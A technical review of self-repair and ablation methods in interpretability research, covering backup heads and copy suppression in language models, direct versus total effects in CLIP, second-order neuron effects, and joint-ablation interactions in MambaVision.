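Rushing and Nanda doubt that backups are a separate kind of head. On more general text, the backup heads sometimes move names without ablation. They also do so when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. One explanation is that both groups respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and the name movers usually respond first because they are in earlier layers.

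### Components that stop opposing the signal

Other heads in GPT-2 small lower the correct name's logit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Copy Suppression* what the most important of these heads does on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because it has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. By their measure, this behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

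Copy suppression causes self-repair because it depends on an earlier prediction. If an experimenter removes the heads that predict a name (the "name movers"), the suppressing heads have less to suppress, and the name's logit partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and compared every later head's direct effect before and after. Two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the total self-repair.

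When the name movers predict a name, backup heads attend to it less, whereas suppressing heads attend to it more. Ablating the name movers reverses both changes, and both reversals make the model more likely to predict the correct name. It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues intervened on the direction that represents the name in the model's output, and most backup heads barely changed, so something else in the name movers' output must affect them.

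### Erasure or repair?

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why a small ablation effect can mean two different things. An early component outputs x, which normally equals the input u, and a later component f responds to it. The final output is

y = x + f(x, u)

If an earlier component adds x to the output and a later component adds f, the output is y = x + f. Setting x to 0 can leave y unchanged in two different cases. In the erasure case, f is always −x, so y is 0 whatever x is. In the repair case, x equals u and f is 0 before the ablation, so x supplies the whole output. Any change to x makes f become u, so y is still u when x is set to 0.

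Real components usually erase or repair only part of a signal. The next example builds on the earlier one, where a head had a direct effect of 3 and removing it lowered the logit by 1.

| Case | Run | Head | Later component | Everything else | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Unmodified model | 3 | −2 | 5 | 6 |
| Erasure | Head ablated | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Repair | Unmodified model | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
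| Repair | Head ablated | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The formula gives a self-repair of 2 in both cases. In the erasure case, the head and the later component's reaction to it together add only 1 to the unmodified model's logit, so the ablation measures the head's net contribution correctly and the direct effect overstates it. In the repair case, all 3 logits reach the output, so the ablation understates the head's contribution. One can distinguish the cases by the later component's contribution to the logit in the unmodified model, which is negative for erasure and close to zero for repair.

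McGrath and colleagues found two kinds of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model with 32 layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking for Honus Wagner's sport, and replaced the output of each attention or MLP layer with its output on 15 other prompts. In their detailed examples, removing one attention layer caused a later attention layer to contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect. Several late MLP layers that normally lowered the logit of the model's preferred answer also lowered it less after the removal.

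At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer with a direct effect of 3 would appear to have an effect of only about 0.9. In earlier layers, attention contributed much of the response. By layer 23, the response came almost entirely from MLP layers that were erasing less. Much of the "Hydra effect" may therefore be reduced erasure rather than the regrowth its name suggests, particularly late in the network.

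### Single neurons, and how noisy repair is

Rushing and Nanda removed a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and, for each token, found the neuron in that layer that repaired the most. On most tokens, this neuron had been lowering the correct logit and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually raised the correct logit, so they would have missed this erasure if they had measured only whole layers.

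A few neurons can account for much of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, the strongest repairing neuron in a layer of 11,008 made up for at least 10% of one removed head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases tested. But the neurons involved differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairing neurons on more than 16% of tokens.

These figures come from sorting neurons by how much they repaired, which favours large positive changes. Rushing and Nanda estimate that roughly 40% of the neurons in the last layer also change slightly, in directions that mostly cancel. The repair from the top few neurons can therefore add up to more than the whole layer's repair.

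"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" measured how common self-repair is on ordinary text by resample-ablating each head of Pythia-1B in turn on a million tokens. For many heads, the correct token's logit dropped on average, but by less than the head's direct effect. Similar results for other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B suggest that partial repair is not limited to the name-prediction task.

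Repair varies widely between tokens, even for heads that seem well repaired on average. On a single token, repair may be close to zero, or it may exceed the direct effect, so that removing a helpful head raises the correct logit. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects that showed no clear relationship to the damage from removing it. Researchers therefore cannot correct an ablation study by assuming that later layers always restore a fixed share of the loss, such as 70%.

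### Layers that correct each other without an ablation

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in intact language models. They compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's contribution tends to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both contributions are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

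Layers do not oppose the previous layer's output at the start of training. In one 7-billion-parameter model, this opposition was not visible after 5% of training and began to appear by 21%. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's output in the next layer's input, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes wrote in the direction of the missing output, mostly in the earlier layers. They caution that these interventions create unusual internal states and that the last result may have a separate cause.

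The correction in Llama 3.1 8B is selective, with the next layer cancelling some directions almost completely and strengthening others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer produces several candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit the context, although they have not tested this explanation directly.

If the same thing happens in an ablation study, removing a layer also removes the next layer's correction, so the damage will be smaller than the direct effect suggests. The similarity figures cannot show how much smaller, because they compare whole vectors and not contributions to one logit. This mechanism also cannot explain all self-repair, because GPT-2 does not show the pattern, yet its small version has the best-documented backup heads.

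### Does the baseline provoke the repair?

Later layers might compensate only because an ablation has put the model in an unusual state. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves, but the results on normalisation made them more cautious. In one test, they ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the final normalisation could compensate. Zeroing the head sometimes raised the correct logit, even though the head had contributed positively to it. An experimenter using only zero ablation could have concluded that the head was harmful.

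Zero ablation does not always have such a strong effect. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 small, zero, mean and resample ablation changed the normalisation by similar amounts. Rushing and Nanda chose some examples for how clearly they showed the effect, so these examples cannot establish how often the choice of baseline matters.

The ablation baseline could also determine whether a backup component responds at all. *Causal scrubbing* describes a hypothetical model whose fallback module responds only to a zero.

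Zero ablation does not explain the compensation in GPT-2 small, because Wang and colleagues replaced activations with means instead of zeros. They calculated the means separately for each sentence template, using sentences with three unrelated names, so the replacements kept the grammar but lost the information about which name was correct. McGrath and colleagues also found compensation when they used activations from other prompts as replacements, as did Rushing and Nanda.

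The strongest evidence that self-repair is not purely an artefact of ablation comes from unmodified models, where copy suppression and opposition between adjacent layers both occur on ordinary text. If a later component normally opposes an earlier one, it should oppose it less after an ablation, whatever the baseline. The backup heads can also move names on other text, which suggests that their response to ablation relies on an existing function.

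Some of the measured compensation could still depend on the baseline. With resampling, for example, later heads might respond to the conflict between the inserted activation and the rest of the prompt. One could test this by replacing the same head's output with zero, a mean and several resampled outputs while holding the final normalisation fixed. If the same later heads compensated each time, they would more likely be responding to the missing information. Another check would be to apply a scrambled disturbance of the same size as the ablation. A later head that also became more active under this disturbance would be responding to more than the missing information.

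### What carries over to vision transformers

Normalisation rescaling follows from the architecture, so it must occur in any vision transformer whose final normalisation comes after the ablated component, but its size has to be measured. CLIP also rescales when it computes cosine similarity, which divides by the length of the image vector. If an ablation shortens that vector, the division partly restores the similarity scores. Like the final normalisation, it scales all class scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

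Backup heads are plausible in vision transformers because the class token can read from the patches in every layer. If a head in layer 9 normally copies evidence of a cat's ear to the class token, removing it leaves that evidence at the patches, where a head in layer 10 can still copy it. Kousar and Zia infer compensation in MambaVision from the damage caused by removing several modules at once. This evidence is indirect because it does not show which later components changed, or whether they repaired the loss or erased less information than usual.

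Low damage after an ablation does not prove that later components compensated. McGrath and colleagues cite earlier work on residual networks for image classification, where layers often do not depend on one another and the network behaves like a collection of shallower networks. Removing a layer from such a network may do little harm because the other layers keep working as before.

Copy suppression as found in GPT-2 cannot occur in the same form in an image classifier, because it requires the model to predict a word that is already in its input, whereas a classifier predicts a label from image patches. A head or MLP layer could still lower the logit of a class that earlier layers favoured too strongly. Removing the earlier support would then produce the same kind of self-repair, but the language-model results do not show that vision transformers contain such components.

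Adjacent layers in vision transformers, however, seem mostly to reinforce each other. Patrawala and colleagues cite a study that found positive similarity between their contributions. A few neurons could still perform erasure, as in the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, which contained erasing neurons even though the layer as a whole usually helped the correct answer.

An experimenter could test these possibilities with the decomposition from the first section by ablating a head, recording the direct effect of every later head and MLP layer on the true class, and comparing each effect with its value in the unmodified model. The sum of the changes in these effects, plus the remainder due to normalisation, equals the self-repair.

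### Where self-repair comes from

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout causes self-repair, because it trains a model to work without some of its activations. But McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout or layer skipping, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, although it could still strengthen it. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. Those models also use separate matrices for reading and predicting words, so the lack of dropout may not be the cause.

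Stochastic depth is a closer match to ablation and is common in vision transformer training. It randomly skips whole layers, leaving only what was already in the residual stream. If a network has 24 attention and MLP layers and training skips each one 10% of the time, only about 8% of training passes use all of them. The network must learn to classify images with some of its layers missing, which should favour backup components. Zeroing a whole layer would also be less unusual for such a network than zeroing a single head, because stochastic depth skips whole layers but not individual heads. The clearest test would be to train the same vision transformer with and without stochastic depth and compare self-repair.

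For models trained without any such method, McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break a component by accident, and that a network with backups would recover more easily. They offer this conjecture partly to explain why a model would use parameters to protect against ablations that never happen in normal use.

Rushing and Nanda discuss another possibility, iterative refinement, in which each layer reduces the error remaining in the residual stream. Later layers would then compensate for a removed one without any dedicated backup. For example, suppose the correct logit starts at 0 and should reach 10, and each of three layers closes half of the remaining gap. The logit ends at 8.75. Removing the first layer, which contributed 5, lowers the final logit by only 1.25, because the other two layers each have a larger gap to close.

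| Run | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 8.75 | |
| Layer 1 removed | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | −1.25 |
| Layer 2 removed | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | −1.25 |
| Layer 3 removed | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 7.5 | −1.25 |

Layer 1 has four times the direct effect of layer 3, but removing either one does the same damage. An ablation study would rank all three layers as equally important.

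Some evidence from language models fits this account. Rushing and Nanda added a head's output to its own input in GPT-2 Medium and found that some heads then contributed less, as if part of their task were already done. Others contributed more, and some showed a mixture of both responses. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) compares each layer's output with the residual stream and finds a phase after the first layer in which layers mostly strengthen what is already there. This is consistent with refinement, but it does not show that the layers correct errors.

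Other evidence suggests that refinement is at most part of the explanation. Rushing and Nanda report informally that later components do not seem to compensate for the removal of heads that attend to the previous token or heads that continue repeated sequences. The name task also relies on heads in different layers to perform different steps. A later head cannot easily replace an earlier step if the layers that depend on that step's result have already run.

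Self-repair may also be a side effect of a mechanism that is useful in ordinary operation. McDougall and colleagues found that removing the direct effect of the main copy-suppressing head changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Training may have favoured that head because it prevents confident mistakes, which incur a high loss. The head would then weaken the effect of many ablations even though it did not develop as a backup.

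## Direct contributions and full ablations in CLIP

Self-repair requires later layers to respond to an ablation. In their 2023 study of CLIP, Gandelsman and colleagues avoided it by not rerunning those layers. They ran the model on each image as usual, recorded what every component added to the final class token, and changed only the recorded values. This measures direct effects, which can differ greatly from the total effects that an ordinary ablation measures. In CLIP, the difference is clearest for the MLP layers.

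### Replacing terms in the final sum

With P for the matrix that projects the final class token into the space shared with text, the sum from the first section gives the image representation r:

r = P z₀ + Σ P aₗ + Σ P mₗ

As before, aₗ and mₗ are the outputs of layer l's attention and MLP. Each aₗ splits further into one vector for every head h and every position i that the head reads:

c(i, l, h) = αᵢ P W zᵢ

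The attention weight αᵢ measures how strongly the class token attends to position i, W is the head's fixed linear map, and zᵢ is the normalised state of the token at that position. Summing over positions gives a head's direct contribution, and summing over heads and layers gives the direct contribution of one image position.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested each group of terms by replacing every term in it with its average over the ImageNet validation set, summing all the terms again and classifying the result. They used three OpenCLIP models, which are open reproductions of CLIP. The table gives the models' zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, meaning their accuracy without training on its labels. The "class-token terms" are the part of the attention output that heads copy from the class token rather than from the patches.

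| Model | Unmodified model | MLP terms replaced | Class-token terms replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 69.37% | 67.32% |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 74.38% | 73.87% |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.89% | 76.29% |

Replacing the direct contributions of all MLPs at once lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 3.2 points. The experimenters replaced the direct contributions of the attention layers cumulatively, starting from the first layer. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four attention layers, then fell sharply.

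Another test on ViT-L-14 kept only the heads of the last four attention layers. It replaced the direct contributions of the other 20 attention layers and all 24 MLPs with means, and reduced each remaining head's output to 60 directions that correspond to text descriptions. Accuracy fell by 2.48 points to 72.77%. Simplifying the remaining heads contributed to this drop, so the replacements alone probably reduced accuracy by less.

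In ViT-B-16, replacing both the MLP terms and the class-token terms leaves accuracy 0.28 points higher than replacing the MLP terms alone. This can't be self-repair, because no layers were rerun after the replacement. Accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, and two changes to the scores can partly offset each other.

*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) repeated the comparison on four CLIP vision transformers, taking means over a batch of images, and again found that attention mattered most. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) adapts CLIP-like models to new datasets by reweighting the outputs of their components. Reweighting only the attention heads worked about as well as reweighting both heads and MLPs, which also supports the finding.

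### Why nothing can compensate

In the previous section's repair example, ablating a head that contributed 3 lowered the score by only 1, because a later component made up for the other 2. Replacing only the head's term in the final sum lowers the score by the full 3, because the later component's contribution stays at its recorded value. The final normalisation also stays fixed, so it can't scale up the remaining terms.

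The method also avoids the other main problem with ablation, which is that later layers receive off-distribution activations. Only a fixed linear map and the comparison with the text vectors follow the change, so a size-matched null is less necessary than in an ordinary ablation.

The direct effect overstates what the model gains from a component when later layers normally cancel part of that component's output. Because all responses are blocked, the cancelling output remains after the component's term is replaced, as in the previous section's erasure example.

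### What the final sum leaves out

The larger drawback is that the decomposition attributes nothing to components that affect the output only through later layers. If an MLP in layer 5 marks the patches that show an ear, and an attention head in layer 9 copies that signal to the class token, the decomposition attributes the whole contribution to the head.

The table's figures suggest that this route matters in CLIP. The class token's own earlier state contributes little through attention, so the late heads must get most of what they add from the patches, which nearly every MLP has processed by then.

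CLIP's MLPs may be important even though they contribute little directly. That finding also depends on the ablation baseline. The MLPs' direct contributions are nearly constant across images, so mean ablation largely preserves them. Zero ablation removes them and could do more damage, because even a constant vector can favour some classes over others on every image.

*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) gives an example of an early MLP that matters later, in ordinary supervised ViT-B models. It runs each image normally and with the patch order scrambled, then copies one component's output from the normal run into the scrambled run to see what that component can restore. In the model with learned position embeddings, the experiment traced positional structure to the first MLP. Copying the last layer's attention output restored little of that structure but 97–100% of the lost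 accuracy.

A component next to the model's output can restore nearly all the accuracy because its own output already contains the results of earlier layers. Its high score therefore doesn't show which layer computed those results.

Studies that build on the CLIP decomposition sometimes choose which components to examine by their direct effects. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025), for example, omits the MLPs partly because their direct impact is limited. This choice is reasonable for a method that edits heads near the output, but it leaves open whether the bias reached those heads through earlier MLPs.

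### Second-order effects of neurons

A year later, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) returned to the MLPs in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, which distinguishes three ways of measuring what a single neuron contributes.

The first-order effect is the direct effect. If a neuron has activation p₀ at the class token and writes along the vector w, this effect is p₀ P w.

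Their "indirect effect" is what this report calls the total effect. They replace the neuron's activation at each token with its mean for that token and rerun the rest of the network.

The second-order effect covers the route through later attention heads. The neuron writes pᵢw to token i, a later head copies it to the class token with weight αᵢ, and the projection carries it to the output. Leaving aside normalisation, the sum over all later layers l′, heads h and tokens i is

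φ = Σ (pᵢ αᵢ) (P W w)

where α and W belong to the head in question. The first bracket depends on the image and the second only on the model's weights. A neuron with activation 4 at the ear patch, read by a head with attention weight 0.25, adds 1 × P W w to the image representation.

They ablated this quantity by replacing φ with its mean over about 5,000 ImageNet training images, for all neurons in a layer at once. In OpenAI's ViT-B-32 CLIP model, ablating layers 8 to 10 (counting from 0) reduced accuracy the most. The attention layers with the largest direct effects are 9 to 11, so these layers come just before or among them. This would be expected if the MLPs produce the information that the late heads copy. In ViT-L-14, the largest drop was smaller and the effect was spread over more layers.

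For layer 9 of ViT-B-32, they compared the second-order ablation with an ordinary one:

| What the experimenters mean-ablated in layer 9 | ImageNet accuracy afterwards | Variance along the main direction |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron activations, with later layers recomputed | 52.3% | 11.0% |
| Second-order effects only | 29.6% | 48.2% |

The ordinary ablation leaves accuracy 22.7 points higher, even though it removes the neurons' image-dependent output from every route, not just one. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair. If they are right, the two layers after the ablated MLP compensate for much of the loss, and an ordinary ablation badly understates how much the layer 9 neurons contribute.

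The gap is good evidence that the rest of the network offsets part of the loss, but self-repair is not the only possible cause. Later MLPs may normally cancel some of what the neurons contribute through attention, and the second-order ablation would leave that cancellation in place, as replacing a head's term does in the erasure example.

The two ablations also remove different things. Suppose that in every image, a neuron has activation 2 at each patch on the left and 0 at each patch on the right. Replacing these activations with their means changes nothing. But if a later head attends to the left in one image and to the right in another, the neuron's second-order effect varies between them, and replacing φ with its mean removes that variation. Some of the 22.7 points may therefore reflect where later heads attend rather than compensation. Comparing later components' direct effects before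 and after an ablation, as in the previous section, would help separate these explanations.

A further test favours second-order effects over total effects as a guide to what neurons do. The researchers described neurons in words, once from their second-order effects and once from their total effects, and used each set of descriptions to generate pictures meant to fool CLIP, such as a dog that the model would classify as a deer. For dog and deer, an average of 22.7 out of 100 pictures succeeded with the second-order descriptions, compared with 6.3 with the total-effect descriptions. The second-order descriptions also did better on the other four pairs of classes, but success rates there were all 8% or lower, and some differences were small compared with the variation between repeats.

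### Neurons that matter on few images

Compensation is only one reason why a neuron may look unimportant. By Gandelsman and colleagues' measure, each neuron has a significant second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images. They could replace its effect with the mean on all other images without much change in accuracy, whereas replacing it on the 100 images with the largest effects did substantial damage. (As in the earlier test, they did this for all neurons in a layer together, each with its own set of images.)

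Two percent of the 50,000 validation images is 1,000 images. If removing one neuron changed a tenth of the predictions on those images from correct to incorrect and had no effect on the rest, overall accuracy would fall by 0.2 percentage points. A researcher looking at the average would probably dismiss the neuron, even if there were no self-repair.

Gandelsman and colleagues also describe redundancy, with many neurons encoding the same concept. Removing one neuron doesn't change the activations of others in its layer, but the removal can be harmless because those others still provide the same evidence. The layer-9 experiment removes all the neurons in the layer together, so its result concerns later layers, not this kind of redundancy.

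The second-order measure, φ, is also incomplete. It follows what attention heads copy, but it omits how a neuron changes where they attend and any route through a later MLP. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) reports that, in a CLIP model with a convolutional network in place of a vision transformer, zeroing individual neurons identified a set of fewer than 18 that change the strength of the attention sink. Such neurons could affect what a head reads from every other position, and φ would not include that influence.

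### Vision transformers other than CLIP

*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* extends the decomposition to models with more complicated architectures. Its algorithm works backwards from the final representation through the recorded computation, splitting the representation at every linear operation and stopping at nonlinear ones. This gives each component's direct contribution without a new derivation for every model.

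Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi replaced layers' direct contributions with mean values, starting from the last layer and moving towards the first. In CLIP and DINOv2, ImageNet accuracy fell quickly to zero. In DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT, all trained on ImageNet, accuracy declined gradually and reached zero only after they had replaced more than half of the layers. Replacing the last four layers of MaxViT barely affected accuracy.

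The order of removal makes these results easier to interpret than those of most direct-effect experiments. Once every layer from some point onwards has been replaced, no later layer is left to respond. Apart from the final normalisation, an ordinary mean ablation of the same layers would give the same result. The slow decline in the ImageNet-trained models therefore can't come from self-repair, so the remaining early contributions must already be enough to classify many images.

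Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-trained models encode useful features redundantly across layers. This fits the curves, but training data may not cause the difference. Only two of the six models were not trained on ImageNet, and the models also differ in training objective and architecture.

They also report that the first few layers of all the models contribute little to the output. This finding again covers only direct contributions, as they acknowledge in their limitations.

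What counts as a direct effect also depends on the architecture. Some models average all the final tokens, so whatever an MLP writes to a patch token contributes directly to the output. In CLIP, which uses only the class token, the same activity would have no direct effect.

### Direct and total effects of the same heads

Few studies measure both effects on one vision model. Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Vision Transformers*, come close with CLIP's ViT-bigG/14, which has 48 layers of 16 heads. They ran the model on a photograph and on random noise. To isolate one head, they took the noise run, moved the head's output x\* strongly towards its output x on the photograph, and fixed all later heads and MLPs at their values from the noise run:

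x_new = x\* + 100 (x − x\*)

An image generator then turned the resulting representation into a picture. If the picture resembled the original photograph, the head's direct contribution carried information about the photograph's content. The researchers next ablated heads in the usual way and measured how much CLIP's output changed.

Ablating heads whose pictures resembled the photograph tended to do more damage. Ablating some of these heads did little damage, however, and Takatsuki and colleagues think this probably reflects the Hydra effect, the compensation that McGrath and colleagues found in a language model.

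The factor of 100 allows a simpler explanation, because it makes the direction of a head's contribution visible but hides its original size. A head could write a very weak signal for "snake" that produces a recognisable snake after amplification. Ablating that head could then have almost no effect, even if nothing compensated for its loss. The study used only eight ImageNet photographs, so it can't show how common either case is. A better test of self-repair would compare the damage from ablating each head with that head's unamplified direct effect.

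*Dyslexify* (2025) ablates heads that make CLIP vulnerable to misleading text in images, but changes only the class token's residual stream. Later layers can respond to the altered class token, while the ablated heads' contributions to the patches stay in place. The damage therefore includes the heads' direct effect and some, but not all, of their indirect effects.

That study also trained linear classifiers on the class token at every layer. Attention layers seemed to add information that these classifiers could use, while MLP layers removed or obscured it. So CLIP's MLPs may alter the class token in ways that matter for some tasks, even though their direct contributions hardly affect ImageNet accuracy.

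### Reading the two effects together

No published study seems to report both direct and total effects for every head and MLP of one vision transformer. Comparing them would require the same images, baseline and metric for both. The logit or similarity score of the true class is a better metric than accuracy for this purpose, because the difference between two effects on a score has a clear meaning.

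The sign of an effect matters as well as its size. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a study of a transformer for particle-physics data, four of the six heads in the circuit that supports classification have negative direct effects, between −1.13 and −2.95. The paper proposes that these heads are useful only in combination with an earlier head, so transplanting one head's output alone creates an inconsistency. A total effect can also be negative, meaning that removing a component improves performance. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports that ablating a single CLIP head can raise average recall in image retrieval by up to 1.2%.

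A large direct effect with a small total effect usually indicates self-repair, which may be a constant feature of how the model computes rather than a special reaction to damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which does not study vision models, argues that later components always offset a fixed fraction of any change in an earlier one, and that zero, mean and resample ablation produce changes of different sizes. If that fraction were 0.6, removing a contribution of 3 would lower the score by 1.2, and removing half of the contribution would lower it by 0.6. Testing several sizes of change on the same CLIP head would show whether the compensation is proportional to the change.

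The table assumes that the experimenter measures both effects on the true-class score.

| Direct effect | Total effect | What the combination can mean |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The component supplies evidence near the output that later layers don't replace. The ablation may also have disturbed later layers, so the total effect could still overstate the loss of information. |
| High | Low | Later components replace the lost contribution, or they normally cancel part of it and stop doing so. Rescaling by the final normalisation can also hide the loss. |
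| Low | High | The component works mainly by feeding later layers, as an early MLP may do. Alternatively, the replacement removed a constant that later layers need or gave them an off-distribution activation. |
| Low | Low | The component may be unnecessary for these images. It may also matter on only a few of them, or feed later layers that can obtain the same information elsewhere. |

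## Removing components together

Ablating heads one at a time cannot show whether a head is useless or whether other heads supply the same evidence. To find out, the experimenter has to ablate two or more heads at once and compare the joint damage with the damage from ablating each alone.

### Joint damage and the sum of single damages

Let D(A) be the damage from ablating component A alone, and D(A, B) the damage from ablating A and B in the same run. The interaction of the two is

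I(A, B) = D(A, B) − D(A) − D(B)

Suppose two heads in a vision transformer both detect cats' ears. Ablating either one lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and ablating both lowers it by 6. The interaction is 6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 5.6 points, and the joint damage is 15 times the sum of the single damages. An engineer who pruned both heads because each looked harmless would expect 200 fewer correct answers on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, but would get 3,000 fewer.

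If the interaction is zero, the damage from removing both components equals the sum of the damages from removing each alone. The interaction can also be negative. For example, head A may mark the patches that show an ear, and a later head B may copy those marks to the class token. Removing either head breaks the same route, so removing one might do 2 points of damage and removing both might still do only 2, which gives an interaction of −2. Adding the single damages would count that loss twice.

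Some interactions appear only among three or more components. The three-way interaction is what remains of the joint damage after subtracting the single damages and the pairwise interactions:

I(A, B, C) = D(A, B, C) − D(A, B) − D(A, C) − D(B, C) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C)

If three heads detect ears and any one of them is enough, ablating one or two of them does no damage, so a study of all pairs would find nothing. The whole loss appears in I(A, B, C). *Conditional Co-Ablation* extends the same construction to sets of any size. The joint effect of a set is the sum of its members' single effects and the interactions of all its subsets with two or more members.

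### Three causes of a large joint effect

A large positive interaction in accuracy can arise from active self-repair, in which head B does more once head A is removed. It can also arise from passive redundancy, in which B does the same as before but a later layer needs only one of the two heads. Another possibility is metric saturation, in which the heads contribute separately but accuracy doesn't change until the correct class has lost enough of its lead over the runner-up.

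A toy model can produce the same accuracy results in all three ways. Its logit for "cat" is 5 higher than its logit for "dog", and removing both heads always lowers this margin by 6, which changes the answer to "dog".

- With self-repair, A supplies 6 logits, and B supplies none until A is gone, then 5.
- With passive redundancy, a later neuron adds 6 logits whenever at least one of the heads reports an ear.
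- With metric saturation, each head adds 3 logits directly.

The table gives the margin lost in each run, in logits.

| Cause | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Interaction | A removed, B held at its original output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Passive redundancy | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Metric saturation | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Whatever the cause, the answer stays "cat" after either single ablation and becomes "dog" after both. If the cause is saturation, the interaction disappears when the experimenter measures the margin instead. The run in the last column distinguishes the other two causes. The experimenter removes A and overwrites B's output with its value from the unmodified model, so B can't respond. The loss rises from 1 to 6 if B was repairing and stays at 0 if B was only redundant.

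Log-probability is not a safe substitute for the margin because it can show an interaction between two contributions that add exactly in logits. In the saturation case, if cat and dog were the only classes, log-probability would fall by 0.12 nats after either single ablation and by 1.31 nats after both, an interaction of about 1.07 nats.

More than one cause can act at once in a real model, and B may repair on some images but not others, so the experimenter should make the comparison on each image before averaging. The experimenter should also hold the final normalisation at its original scale. Layer order also helps distinguish the causes, because heads in the same layer can't repair each other, although a later component may react to the loss of both.

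### Groups of modules in MambaVision

Kousar and Zia mean-ablated all the attention modules together in models from MambaVision, a hybrid of attention and Mamba modules, then did the same for all the Mamba modules. They measured the effects on the full ImageNet validation set. Removing all six attention modules of MambaVision-T lowered accuracy by 20.58 points, although the drops from removing each one alone add up to only 2.96 points.

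Part of this excess could come from the size of the combined disturbance, so Kousar and Zia repeated the group ablations with size-matched nulls. Scrambling each module separately makes this control too mild because it doesn't preserve the angles between the modules' disturbances. Six disturbances of length 1 that point the same way add up to a length of 6, while six that are perpendicular to one another add up to only √6, or about 2.4. They therefore ran a second version that applies one shuffle to all the modules of a stage, which preserves the angles. The last column of the table gives the joint damage from these aligned nulls divided by the sum of the damage from the single nulls.

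| Model | Group | Sum of single damages (points) | Joint damage (points) | Ratio | Ratio for aligned nulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 6 attention modules | 2.96 | 20.58 | 6.96 | 2.52 |
| MambaVision-T | 6 Mamba modules | 1.06 | 3.90 | 3.67 | 1.62 |
| MambaVision-S | 5 attention modules | 1.79 | 9.32 | 5.20 | 2.05 |
| MambaVision-S | 7 Mamba modules | 0.78 | 3.14 | 4.04 | 1.87 |
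| MambaVision-B | 7 attention modules | 1.08 | 9.10 | 8.44 | 1.39 |
| MambaVision-B | 8 Mamba modules | 0.51 | 2.42 | 4.76 | 1.59 |

Alignment matters in MambaVision-T, which loses 4.22 points under the attention null with separate shuffles and 7.81 with a shared shuffle. The real ablation lowers the score by a further 12.77 points compared with the aligned null (95% interval 12.45 to 13.09). When modules were disturbed one at a time, the real and scrambled disturbances did almost equal damage. The model therefore depends heavily on what its attention modules compute for each image, which single ablations did not show.

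Kousar and Zia call the hidden effect compensation, but accuracy alone can't show which of the three causes is at work. The aligned nulls control for some metric saturation because they also shrink the margins, but a real ablation that shrinks them somewhat further could still change many more answers. The residual stream gives better evidence that the network itself responds differently. After the last block, the two group ablations of MambaVision-T had displaced the stream by 37% and 47% of its length, against 25% and 29% for the aligned nulls. Saturation of the accuracy metric can't produce that gap. It is still unknown whether the remaining modules were repairing the damage or were merely redundant, because nobody has run the test that holds them at their original outputs.

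Losses compound less when the intervention is gentler. Mamba modules compute some of their parameters separately for each image. MambaVision-T loses at most 0.23 points when these parameters are fixed at their averages in any one module, and 1.14 points when they are fixed in all six. The combined loss is 1.54 times the sum of the individual losses.

#### Pairs

Kousar and Zia tested all 66 pairs of the twelve modules in MambaVision-T. Nine pairs had a significant interaction after correction for multiple tests, and in all nine, removing both modules together did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Six of the nine were among the 15 attention pairs and three were among the 15 Mamba pairs. None of the 36 mixed pairs had a significant interaction.

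Seven of the nine pairs were also direct neighbours, so the effects of type and closeness are hard to separate. Two pairs of neighbours with different types showed interactions of only 0.10 and 0.11 points, neither significant. Kousar and Zia conclude that compensation depends on type and not just on closeness. This is reasonable, but it rests on two pairs.

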